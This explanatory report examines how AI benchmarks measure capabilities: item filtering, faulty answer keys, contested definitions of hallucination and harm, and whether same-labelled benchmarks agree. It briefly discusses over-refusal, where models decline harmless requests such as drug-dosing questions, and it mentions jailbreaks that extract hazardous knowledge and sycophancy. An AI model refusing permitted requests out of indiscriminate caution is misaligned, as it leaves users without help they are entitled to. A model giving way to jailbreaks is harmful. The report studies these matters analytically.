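The top three models made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Most of Gemini's mistakes, and many of the open models' failures, came from running out of space to answer. Filing taxes doesn't require adding numbers that long, so the concern about larger numbers is out of date for the leading models of late 2026, at least for plain arithmetic. None of these studies tested the concern directly by giving those models AIME problems with deliberately enlarged numbers.

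AIME's numbers may not be very easy for models either. *SymCode* (2025) reports that having GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write and run code raised its AIME score by 13.3 points over the best prose-only method. Running code can prevent logical errors as well as arithmetic ones, so this gain doesn't show that arithmetic was the only problem. The general point about unrepresentative exams still holds, but the example is weaker than it once was.

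### Items chosen because models failed

Designers who want a hard benchmark sometimes keep only the items that current models get wrong. The best-known case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 academic questions. The organisers tried each submitted question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short, exact answer went to expert reviewers only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go to reviewers if one model got it right, since the correct answer might have been a lucky guess.

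Selecting questions that models answer incorrectly is a practical way to find hard ones when models have mastered the older tests. Because this selects strongly on the outcome, a score of 10% would not mean that a model knows a tenth of what experts know. The organisers acknowledged that low scores were partly by design, and warned against reading much into small gains near zero.

Some of those gains would appear even if the models never improved. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly. A designer runs it once and keeps the 500 or so items it gets wrong. The model scores 0% on those items in that run, but it will score about 50% on a retest, because the items it failed are no harder for it than the ones it passed. If the designer kept only the items the model failed five times in a row, about 31 would remain, and the model would still get about half of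 them right on the next run.

Real items differ more than this. If the model has a 90% chance on half the items and a 10% chance on the other half, keeping only the items it fails once removes most of the easy ones, and the retest score is 18%. Requiring five failures would lower the score to about 10%. The jump on a retest is therefore largest when a model's answers are least consistent. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) gives an example of inconsistency from 780 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on each of the 30 questions in the 2025 AIME. The model did well on many questions, but it struggled with questions 10 and 12 and answered them correctly only occasionally. A designer who ran the model once would probably have kept both as questions it couldn't solve.

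The same selection can distort rankings. Suppose, in the example with 90% and 10% items, that a second model is equally good overall but has unrelated strengths and weaknesses. If the designer filters only against the first model, the first will score 18% on the remaining items and the second will still score about 50%. A new model can therefore beat the models used as filters partly because it fails on different items.

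Keeping only the items that models fail also raises the share of items with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the item is kept. If 5% of submitted items have wrong keys and models fail 20% of the rest, about 21% of the items that pass the filter will have wrong keys. Expert reviewers then have to find these errors among questions that few people can answer.

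*HLE-Verified* (2026) describes an audit in which experts and models checked Humanity's Last Exam for wrong answers and ambiguous questions. The first stage confirmed 668 items, or 27% of the benchmark, as correct. Some of the remaining 73% needed only repairs, and others might be impossible to settle, so not all of them are wrong. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, which suggests that faulty items had lowered their scores considerably. The gain may overstate the effect of the faults, however, because the audit used models to cross-check answers. Items on which models' answers match the key are easier to confirm and also easier for models to get right.

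Stricter checking can also reject more good items. *VeRA* (2026) used 50 AIME items to calibrate a test of whether an AI judge could tell a correct answer from altered ones. When the judge had to be right in four trials out of five, the test let through one bad item and rejected three good ones. When the judge had to be right in all five, the test let through no bad items but rejected fourteen good ones. If the rejected items are mostly ones that are difficult for the judge, stricter checking will also make the benchmark easier.

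### When item choice matters most

A ranking is fragile when the models' scores are close, and also when different items rank the models differently. To measure the second problem, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six models by their overall results on a benchmark and had each model answer every item 20 times. They flagged items where weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they flagged 4 to 8% of the items, depending on which six models they used. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they flagged 48 to 58%.

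A single scale of difficulty, as in the ImageNet formula, therefore describes MATH reasonably well but GPQA poorly. Replacing a third of the MATH items probably wouldn't change the order of these models much, but the same change to GPQA could easily reorder them. Some of the disagreement on GPQA may have other causes. Many of the models were small, so their scores on such hard questions may have been too close to rank reliably. Hu and colleagues also found errors in questions and scoring when they inspected flagged items.

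Item selection can affect claims about absolute performance even when the ranking is the same on every item. By 2019, image models had surpassed people on some measures. When Recht and colleagues tested people on CIFAR-10, they did about as well on the new images that were hardest for models as on the original ones. Every model in the study had done worse on the new images, so the choice of images affected the size of any lead over people, and possibly who was ahead.

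## What do benchmark authors disagree about when they define a capability?

Two research teams could each draw a random sample of items, test the same two models for "hallucination" and still disagree about which model hallucinates more, because they count different things as hallucinations. Bean and colleagues judged nearly half of the definitions in their review to be contested. Some authors leave a word undefined or use it in a sense that others don't. Others roughly agree on the parts of an ability but weight them differently, or rely on moral judgements that their readers may reject.

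### Four kinds of disagreement

A benchmark may have no definition of what it measures, or one so general that it leaves many cases unclear. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, test whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyping sentence than to an alternative. In *Position*, a paper that applies measurement theory from the social sciences to AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out that both benchmarks define a stereotype only in general terms, leaving it unclear, for example, whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build the benchmarks had to rely on their own understandings of the term, which could contradict each other.

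Benchmark authors who state their definitions can still define the same capability differently. According to Wallach and colleagues, MATH, a set of competition problems, relates mathematical reasoning to "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath relates it to "AI's potential contributions to mathematical research". A student can excel in competitions and still be a poor researcher, so a high score on MATH would not show that a model could contribute to mathematical research.

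Composite definitions leave room for disagreement about how to weight the parts. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined the construct as a composite, such as "agentic capabilities", which include recognising what a user wants and producing correctly structured output. Another 36.5% treated the construct as a single whole, such as the ability to navigate a two-dimensional map.

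The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) describes its Intelligence Index as a "composite measure of model capabilities across tasks reflecting real-world usage today". The June 2026 version gave a weight of 16% to Terminal-Bench, in which models carry out computer tasks by typing commands, and 6% to CritPt, a test of research-level physics. The October version gives updated forms of the two tests 10% each and no longer includes GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks that carried the largest weight in June. A model that scored 20 points higher than another on CritPt, 20 points lower on Terminal-Bench and the same on everything else would be 2 points behind overall with the June weights and level with the October ones. There is no agreed figure for how much of the real-world use of AI resembles physics research, so neither version is a mistake.

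Other definitions depend on values. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of toxic language, uses an automated classifier called Perspective to score what models write (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). Perspective's developers define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make somebody leave a discussion. Wallach and colleagues work through a different measure, of text that demeans social groups, as an illustration rather than a published benchmark. They start from a definition that covers "dehumanizing or offensive associations" and threats to people's security or dignity.

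Perspective's definition of toxicity covers a foul-mouthed complaint about a train company, even though the complaint demeans no social group. Wallach and colleagues suggest that disabled people might want a measure of demeaning text to include a polite remark that a disabled colleague is "inspirational". More data wouldn't settle whether the remark is demeaning, because two people can agree about all of its effects and still disagree about what respect requires.

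### Where each disagreement enters

Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels, adapting a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001.

| Level | What it contains | Example: demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings that people attach to a word | Every social group, and every idea of what demeans it |
| Systematised concept | One explicit definition, tied to things that somebody can observe | Certain groups, and a list of patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease |
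| Measurement instrument | The procedure for observing and scoring them | Annotators, their guidelines and a rule for adding up the patterns they find |
| Measurements | The resulting numbers | The number of patterns in each text |

When authors use the same word in different senses, they start from the same background concept but systematise it differently. Authors who leave the word undefined skip this step. Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often go straight from a background concept to an instrument in this way, which makes it hard to know what the instrument measures. An annotator may then have to decide which cases count while halfway through a batch of sentences.

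The weights on a capability's parts belong to the systematised concept, because a full definition specifies how the parts combine. If the authors don't choose weights, the scoring rule sets them by default. In MMLU, for example, subjects with more questions count for more.

Value judgements can enter a test for demeaning text at two points. Its designers first decide which groups and which insults to include, and then whom to employ as annotators. Sociolinguists may be best at recognising patterns of demeaning language, members of the groups have experienced them, and crowdworkers are probably the cheapest.

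These disagreements all look the same in the results, where a reader sees only two different numbers. A large difference between two instruments that share a systematised concept suggests a fault in at least one of them. Wallach and colleagues note that when the concepts differ, the cause could be the definitions, the instruments or both.

Sampling is traditionally not part of the four levels. It matters when researchers apply an instrument to a set of data and must say what population the data represent.

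Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that real work is less orderly than this sequence, because designers often go back and revise the definition when an instrument proves too expensive or impractical. Such revision is reasonable in moderation. But a designer who finds that only final answers are easy to check may end up defining reasoning as getting the right final answer, so that convenience shapes the definition as well as the choice of items.

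### Counting hallucinations

Loosely speaking, a language model "hallucinates" when it presents something false or unfounded as fact. To measure how often this happens, benchmark designers have to decide what counts as a hallucination and what to divide the count by.

Artificial Analysis measures hallucination with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis, on subjects that include law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that models answer from memory, without documents or search tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

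hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

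These figures can be quite different from the share of questions that a model gets wrong. In an invented example with 100 questions, model A answers 80 correctly and 12 wrongly, and declines 8. Model B answers 40 correctly and 15 wrongly, and declines 45.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| questions not answered correctly | 12/20 = 60% | 15/60 = 25% |
| all questions | 12/100 = 12% | 15/100 = 15% |
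| questions attempted | 12/92 = 13% | 15/55 = 27% |

Model A looks far worse in the first row and better in the other two. Learning more could even raise its rate in the first row. If it learned the answers to four of the questions it used to decline, it would still give 12 wrong answers, but out of only 16 questions it didn't get right, or 75%.

The same reversal occurs with real models. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of answers that are right minus the percentage that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest, at 67. It gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which imply that it gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus 5.5 therefore hallucinates less by the firm's definition, although it gives more wrong answers to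 the same questions.

Which measure is better depends on what the user wants to know. Someone choosing a model to answer questions like these would probably care more about the total number of false answers. A developer training a model to admit ignorance needs to know how it responds when it lacks the answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had dropped from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The model declined to answer much more often, and a test of accuracy alone would have missed most of that change.

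*Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. If a benchmark counts only wrong answers, this model would have a hallucination rate of zero despite being useless. That is a good reason to report accuracy alongside the hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis does.

Declining to answer isn't always better than trying. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as writing code for a new feature, it is useful to try even if the attempt might fail. On that view, whether a wrong answer is a hallucination or a reasonable attempt depends partly on the task.

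Some benchmarks use "hallucination" to mean a statement that a source text doesn't support. Harvey LAB-AA, for example, gives AI agents 120 legal tasks and checks their work against each task's documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. Under a source-based definition, a memo that faithfully repeats a false statement from the file contains no hallucination, but one that adds a true fact from outside the file might. AA-Omniscience provides no file and marks answers only against the facts, so it would count the false statement as a hallucination but not the true one.

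Which model looks more accurate can also depend on whether an evaluation counts incorrect claims or responses that contain them. When OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models on real ChatGPT traffic, it reported both the share of claims that were incorrect and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. Among the older models, o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o on the first measure (12.7% against 12.9%) and slightly worse on the second (22.0% against 20.6%). These gaps are small and could be noise. But there is reason to expect such reversals, because a response with more claims has more chances to include a major error, and o3's responses contained more correct claims on average.

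This vocabulary encourages two mistakes that psychologists have named. The *jingle fallacy* is assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name, as a reader might with AA-Omniscience and the legal benchmark. The *jangle fallacy* is assuming that two tests measure different things because their names differ. OpenAI's chart is titled "Factuality" and has an axis labelled "Hallucination Rate", and both refer to the same results. Someone who saw the two words in separate reports might think they described two different qualities of the model.

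### Does reasoning include the steps?

Wallach and colleagues found that descriptions of mathematics benchmarks usually give some idea of what their authors count as reasoning, but they differ on whether the score reflects the answers, the accuracy of the steps, or how many of the steps are redundant. For example, three models might attempt the same problem. Model C makes an invalid step but reaches the right answer by luck. Model D reasons correctly until it slips in the final addition. Model E gets everything right but checks the same result four times. C and E would pass a test of answers, and D would fail. A test of steps could rank D above C, and a test that penalised redundancy would give E a lower score.

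The argument for examining the steps a model takes is that it can reach the right answer in the wrong way. Wallach and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data. That frequency should not affect a system that can do the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest that authors who can't agree on what reasoning is could at least state what it isn't, such as repeating memorised answers.

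Grading the steps doesn't fully solve this problem, because a model can memorise a proof as well as an answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't count imitating steps seen in training as reasoning, so a reader can't tell whether even a flawless solution meets their definition without knowing what the model was trained on. The steps a model writes down may also differ from the computation that produced its answer. Grading answers is sensible if the claim is only that a model solves certain problems reliably. Claims about how it solves them need other evidence, such as tests with altered problems.

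Authors also disagree about where reasoning stops and knowledge begins. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 "reasoning" questions and 500 "knowledge" questions, treating each as needing mainly one or the other. Bean and colleagues observe that the two are hard to separate in tests of commonsense reasoning. Elsewhere in Artificial Analysis' catalogue, "reasoning" means solving olympiad mathematics problems in one benchmark and extracting and combining information from long documents in another. A model that recalls text in its prompt very accurately might do very well on the second benchmark and badly on the first.

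Freiesleben proposes starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists already use to describe human abilities. The theory treats reasoning as a weighted composite of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence, judging a syllogism and planning several moves ahead. It treats working memory and retrieval from long-term memory as separate abilities, but predicts that people who are good at one ability will tend to be good at the others. By this standard, a benchmark made up entirely of syllogisms tests only one part of reasoning.

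One advantage of a human theory is that people reading about a model will interpret "reasoning" in the human sense anyway. Freiesleben accepts that abilities may be related differently in language models than in humans, so the theory could be a poor guide to the models. It would still give authors a shared definition, and they would have to say where they departed from it.

### Whose norms decide what is harmful?

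Disputes over "bias" were prominent well before the current generation of models. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, which criticized fairness benchmarks. Wallach and colleagues, who include Blodgett, cite it to support their complaint that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs lack a precise definition.

A more precise definition would have made the choices visible, but people could still have objected to them. In their example, Wallach and colleagues consider women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and they acknowledge that any such selection gives other groups a lower priority. They also say a critic might object that their list of linguistic patterns leaves out common slurs. Anyone who accepts the definition should be able to see that as an oversight. Deciding whether to add the word "inspirational" to the list is harder, because disabled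 people may disagree about it.

A norm that works for measurement can also cause trouble when used to control what a model writes. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a company that uses a measure of demeaning text to decide which outputs to suppress. The system might then withhold text from disabled users who ask for help writing about their own lives.

Much of the difficulty in defining "harmlessness" is deciding whether a refusal is harmless. A model that declined every question about recreational drugs would get a perfect score on a test that penalized only dangerous answers. A charity that works with drug users might count many of those refusals as failures, on the grounds that people who can't get advice about doses are more likely to overdose. The charity's test could use the same questions and differ only in the answer key.

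Once enough people use a benchmark, its norms can become a standard that few of them chose. Branford and Kraft argue that this has happened with toxicity. Perspective's scores have become the accepted way to classify toxic language and form part of larger test suites for language models, even though they have known biases and the service is about to close. Branford and Kraft add that elite Western institutions created most of the popular question-answering benchmarks examined in an earlier study by Kraft and colleagues, and that benchmarks are likely to reflect their creators' priorities.

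The origin of a norm doesn't show that it is wrong, and many harmful requests are not controversial. Hardly anyone thinks a model should help a user poison a neighbour, so a safety benchmark made up mostly of such items can be less contested than the word "harmlessness" suggests. But when it also contains disputed items, about drugs or religion for example, readers can't tell from the score how many there are or which answers to them count as correct.

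### When both definitions are useful

Different fields may need different definitions of the same word. Branford and Kraft point out that a software engineer may want to measure mathematical ability to find out how accurate a model will be in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. The engineer can ignore how the model gets its answers if they are right, but the scientist may learn more from a model that makes the same mistakes as a child, so a single official definition would serve at least one of them badly.

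Bean and colleagues similarly advise authors to state which definition they are using when a term has several. They also accept that combining several measures of a concept can help when no single measure is adequate. Benchmark authors can therefore use a contested definition, but they are at fault if they leave it unstated, because readers will then supply their own and may not notice that they have done so.

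## Do benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing?

Two tests of reasoning should rank models in roughly the same order (convergent validity), and each should agree less closely with tests of something else (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checks both using results on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models very differently. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks agreed well, but those with different labels agreed as closely as those with the same label, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities.

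### How the comparison worked

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each. The open models had between half a billion and 685 billion parameters, and they also tested closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

Designers describe their constructs in many ways, so the team assigned the labels itself. It applied "safety detection" both to a benchmark described as testing "safety discrimination capabilities" and to one whose material was called a "content safety dataset". Some labels are loose. "Unsafe behaviour", for example, covers both WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Weak agreement among benchmarks that share such a label may only mean that the label is too broad.

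The team dropped eight benchmarks before the analysis. Four barely separated the best model from the median one. The other four ranked three models differently from an earlier evaluation, apparently because models lost marks for the form of their answers. One of these, bAbI, required one-word answers, but 52 of its 1,000 items needed two words, such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on those items.

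The team calculated a rank correlation for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if the models are in the same order on both benchmarks, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

### One ability or two?

Two benchmarks can produce similar rankings even though the pattern of right and wrong answers differs. Desai and colleagues therefore also looked at individual items in the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, using *item response theory*. In its simplest form, the theory says that

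probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. Nobody observes θ or b, so a program finds the values that best fit the whole table of answers. A common extension multiplies (θ − b) by the item's *discrimination*, which is higher for items that separate strong and weak models more sharply. With a discrimination of 2, the 73% would be 88%.

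For each pair of benchmarks, the team hid a fifth of the answers and predicted whether each was correct, once using a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once using a separate ability for each. The team scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. If separate abilities don't improve the AUC, one ability describes the two benchmarks as well as two abilities do.

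| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability label (average) | 0.012 |
| Same safety label (average) | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

All the gains are small, so they are mainly useful for comparing one kind of pair with another. The published confidence intervals are very narrow, but the team calculated them by resampling items, so they don't show how much the gains would vary with a different set of models.

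The two methods usually gave similar answers. One exception was the pairing of CALM, a bias benchmark, with EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark. Their rank correlation of 0.57 suggests that they have a good deal in common, but assuming separate abilities improved the predictions for this pair by 0.063, about as much as for refusal and over-refusal.

### Safety benchmarks

The average rank correlation was 0.29 higher between benchmarks that shared a capability label than between benchmarks that shared a safety label. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often close to zero or negative. The gap between capability and safety was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so old, weak models don't explain the gap. However, the later group includes no models close to the leading ones of late 2026.

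*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread with more models and fewer benchmarks. The researchers collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for *factors*, underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations between scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. Five of the benchmarks were presented as tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, but they were spread across all three factors. One of the five, Do-Not-Answer, was grouped with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

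Some safety benchmarks with the same label did agree. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the best-known refusal tests, had a correlation of 0.89 in this study.

Desai and colleagues single out refusal and over-refusal as labels whose benchmarks measure different things, as intended. Refusal benchmarks reward models for declining harmful requests. A model could get a perfect score by declining everything, so designers added over-refusal benchmarks, which reward models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The two kinds of benchmark had an average rank correlation of −0.42, and treating them as separate abilities helped more than it did for any other pair of labels.

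This is good evidence that over-refusal benchmarks detect something that refusal benchmarks miss, but weaker evidence of two separate traits. If models differed only in how cautious they were, the most cautious would score highest on refusal benchmarks and lowest on over-refusal benchmarks. The single-ability version can't represent this pattern, because it assumes that a more able model does better on both. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of some other benchmarks to avoid this problem, but don't mention doing so here. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put HarmBench and an over-refusal benchmark at opposite ends of one factor, which they call "refusal strictness". A buyer should still look at both scores, since a high refusal score could come from good judgement or from indiscriminate caution.

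### The general factor

Capability benchmarks have the opposite problem, because scores on nearly all of them correlate. When Desai and colleagues excluded summarisation, which stood apart, the average correlation between benchmarks with different capability labels was the same, to two decimal places, as between benchmarks with the same label.

Psychologists have known of a milder version of this pattern since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, *g*. One way to measure its strength is to find the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this average typically captures 40 to 60% of the variation between people. For 19 language models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics,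 science and programming, it captured 90%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor accounting for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

A strong general factor makes it hard to tell whether two labels refer to different skills. In an invented example, a model's score on a test is the sum of its general ability, its skill in the subject and luck. Skill and luck each have a standard deviation of 5 points across models. General ability has a standard deviation of 20 points in a sample of large and small models, but only 3 points among leading models. The expected correlation between two tests is the variance they share divided by the total variance.

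| Models in the sample | Two tests of the same skill | Tests of two different skills |
|---|---|---|
| Large and small | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Leading only | 0.58 | 0.15 |

The tests and skills are the same in both rows. The difference between the two correlations is obvious among the leading models, but so small in the mixed sample that a study of 53 models might well miss it. Desai and colleagues' sample was very mixed, and splitting it by release date left large and small models in both halves. Their result shows that knowledge and reasoning benchmarks don't separate across such a range of models, but they might still separate among models of similar general ability, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing between. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for general ability, and suggest that future studies subtract it first.

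Krakauer distinguishes the statistical fact that scores rise together from the theory that a single capacity makes them rise. There are several reasons to doubt the theory for AI models. Each new model is supposed to improve on its predecessors, so in a sample that covers several years, later models tend to do better than early ones at everything. Developers also train their models on overlapping text from the internet and tune them with the same well-known benchmarks in mind. On a set of four benchmarks, the general factor's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when models specialised for reasoning appeared. The second figure comes from only four models, so the decline is weak evidence at best.

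### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns argues that the general factor is partly a stand-in for a model's number of parameters. He analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Model size, which was not included in the factor analysis, statistically explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

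His alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, includes size explicitly. It has two steps:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + residual

transformed score = weighted sum of capabilities + task-specific error

The residual allows two models of the same size to differ in a capability. The task-specific error covers peculiarities such as confusing wording. Kearns transforms the scores because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, starting at the guessing rate and levelling off near 100%. Apart from scaling constants, the transformed score is log((s − c)/(1 − s)), where s is the accuracy and c is the guessing rate. The transformation stretches differences near the guessing rate and near 100%, which a straight-line model would understate.

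With these changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first covered mostly simple tasks, such as counting and reading dates, and began to rise at the smallest model sizes. The second covered logical deduction and sarcasm. The third involved keeping track of several changes in sequence and appeared mainly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the general ability was illusory.

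Kearns's results don't fully support that conclusion. When he transformed the scores but left size out, he got almost the same three factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size seems to have made little difference. All three new factors also rise with size, so a model that is strong on one will tend to be strong on the others. When he removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

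The case for including size is mixed too. Including it improved two measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of fit alone. Kearns also tested prediction. For each of the 19 tasks, he estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18, fitted the results to the weakest 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. His method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that extracts capabilities without allowing for task-specific error. His method did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

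Size alone did much worse, with an error of 3.56, so scores on other tasks evidently contain a lot of useful information that size does not. Some of that information is probably general, since a recent small model can outperform an older model several times its size on most tasks. Size is part of the general factor and shouldn't be ignored, but Kearns's data don't show that the rest of the factor is an illusion.

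### Agreement caused by the format

Scores on two benchmarks can also correlate because both benchmarks grade answers in the same way. To test this, Desai and colleagues sorted their reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference, and free answers that another language model judges. They then estimated how much a shared label and a shared format each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. When they grouped the benchmarks only by whether a model judged the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and that for label fell to −0.058.

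The second pair of numbers is less impressive than it looks because label and format nearly coincided. Going by the published lists, every model-judged benchmark in this comparison was a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark used another format. Only about 35 of 190 pairs shared a label or a format but not both. Sixteen of these combined a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark, and they would agree anyway if general ability drove both. The other 19 involved the multiple-choice part of one benchmark, SG-Bench. The three-way comparison is fairer because the reasoning benchmarks included both multiple-choice and free-answer tests, though the refusal label and format still largely coincided.

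SG-Bench tests safety in several formats. The model rankings from its multiple-choice part were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from free-answer refusal tests. The format may change the skill being tested as well as the scoring, since a model that can pick the safer of two options might still comply when somebody asks for the dangerous one.

The bias benchmarks provide stronger evidence, since several of them report separate scores for gender and race. If "gender bias" were a consistent property of models, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree. But the average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. Some models may well be biased about both gender and race, but that wouldn't explain the gap, because it would raise the agreement between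 benchmarks too. Most likely, each benchmark's tasks and scoring rule affect its scores more than the choice of group does.

Format could also explain one of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' three factors. The factor, which they call "contextual harm", consists of AdvBench, which tests refusals, and Health-ORSC, which uses medical requests. Their scores had a correlation of 0.58, and they are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for particular strings of text. With only two benchmarks in the factor, it is impossible to tell whether they share a construct or a scoring method.

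### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ is one of the most widely used tests of social bias. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that relies on a stereotype might answer "John", but so might a model that misreads the text.

Desai and colleagues correlated BBQ accuracy with scores on the other benchmarks in their study, ignoring the sign of each correlation. BBQ's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This comparison alone is weak evidence that BBQ measures reasoning. The other bias benchmarks agree so little with each other that even an excellent new test of bias might correlate poorly with them. General ability could also raise its correlation with reasoning benchmarks.

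Other studies suggest the same thing, though. In a 2023 analysis of 29 models, Burnell and colleagues found that BBQ grouped with mathematics tests. *BenchMIRT*, which the non-profit research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, used the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It applies a version of item response theory in which a model can have several abilities and each question has a separate discrimination value for each ability. Without information about what the benchmarks were for, the analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. BBQ aligned much more strongly with reasoning than with safety.

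BBQ may still measure bias in models that reason well. A strong model is unlikely to misread a sentence about a gym, so if it answers "John", a stereotype is a plausible reason. In weaker models, the score mixes stereotyping with misreading. Desai and colleagues checked the announcements of 11 commercial models released between April 2025 and March 2026. Three reported BBQ accuracy, and for two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was the only bias benchmark reported. If that score improves from one generation to the next, the gain could come from better reading, without any reduction in bias.

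In another bias test, from the DecodingTrust suite, a model uses details such as education, race and gender to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and loses marks if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows about real income gaps may produce larger differences and so score worse. Scores on this test correlated negatively with knowledge benchmarks, and this correlation was on average 0.14 stronger than the test's correlation with other bias benchmarks.

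WMDP has a similar problem. It tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause serious harm. When it is used as a safety test, a wrong answer or a refusal counts as the desired result. Ai2 found that WMDP scores depended more on reasoning than on safety, with stronger reasoners looking less safe. A small model can score well because it doesn't know the answers, while a capable model has to refuse, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on 666 of the 1,000 questions in Desai and colleagues' test. The score doesn't distinguish ignorance from refusal, but the difference matters if someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, because a jailbreak can only extract knowledge the model has.

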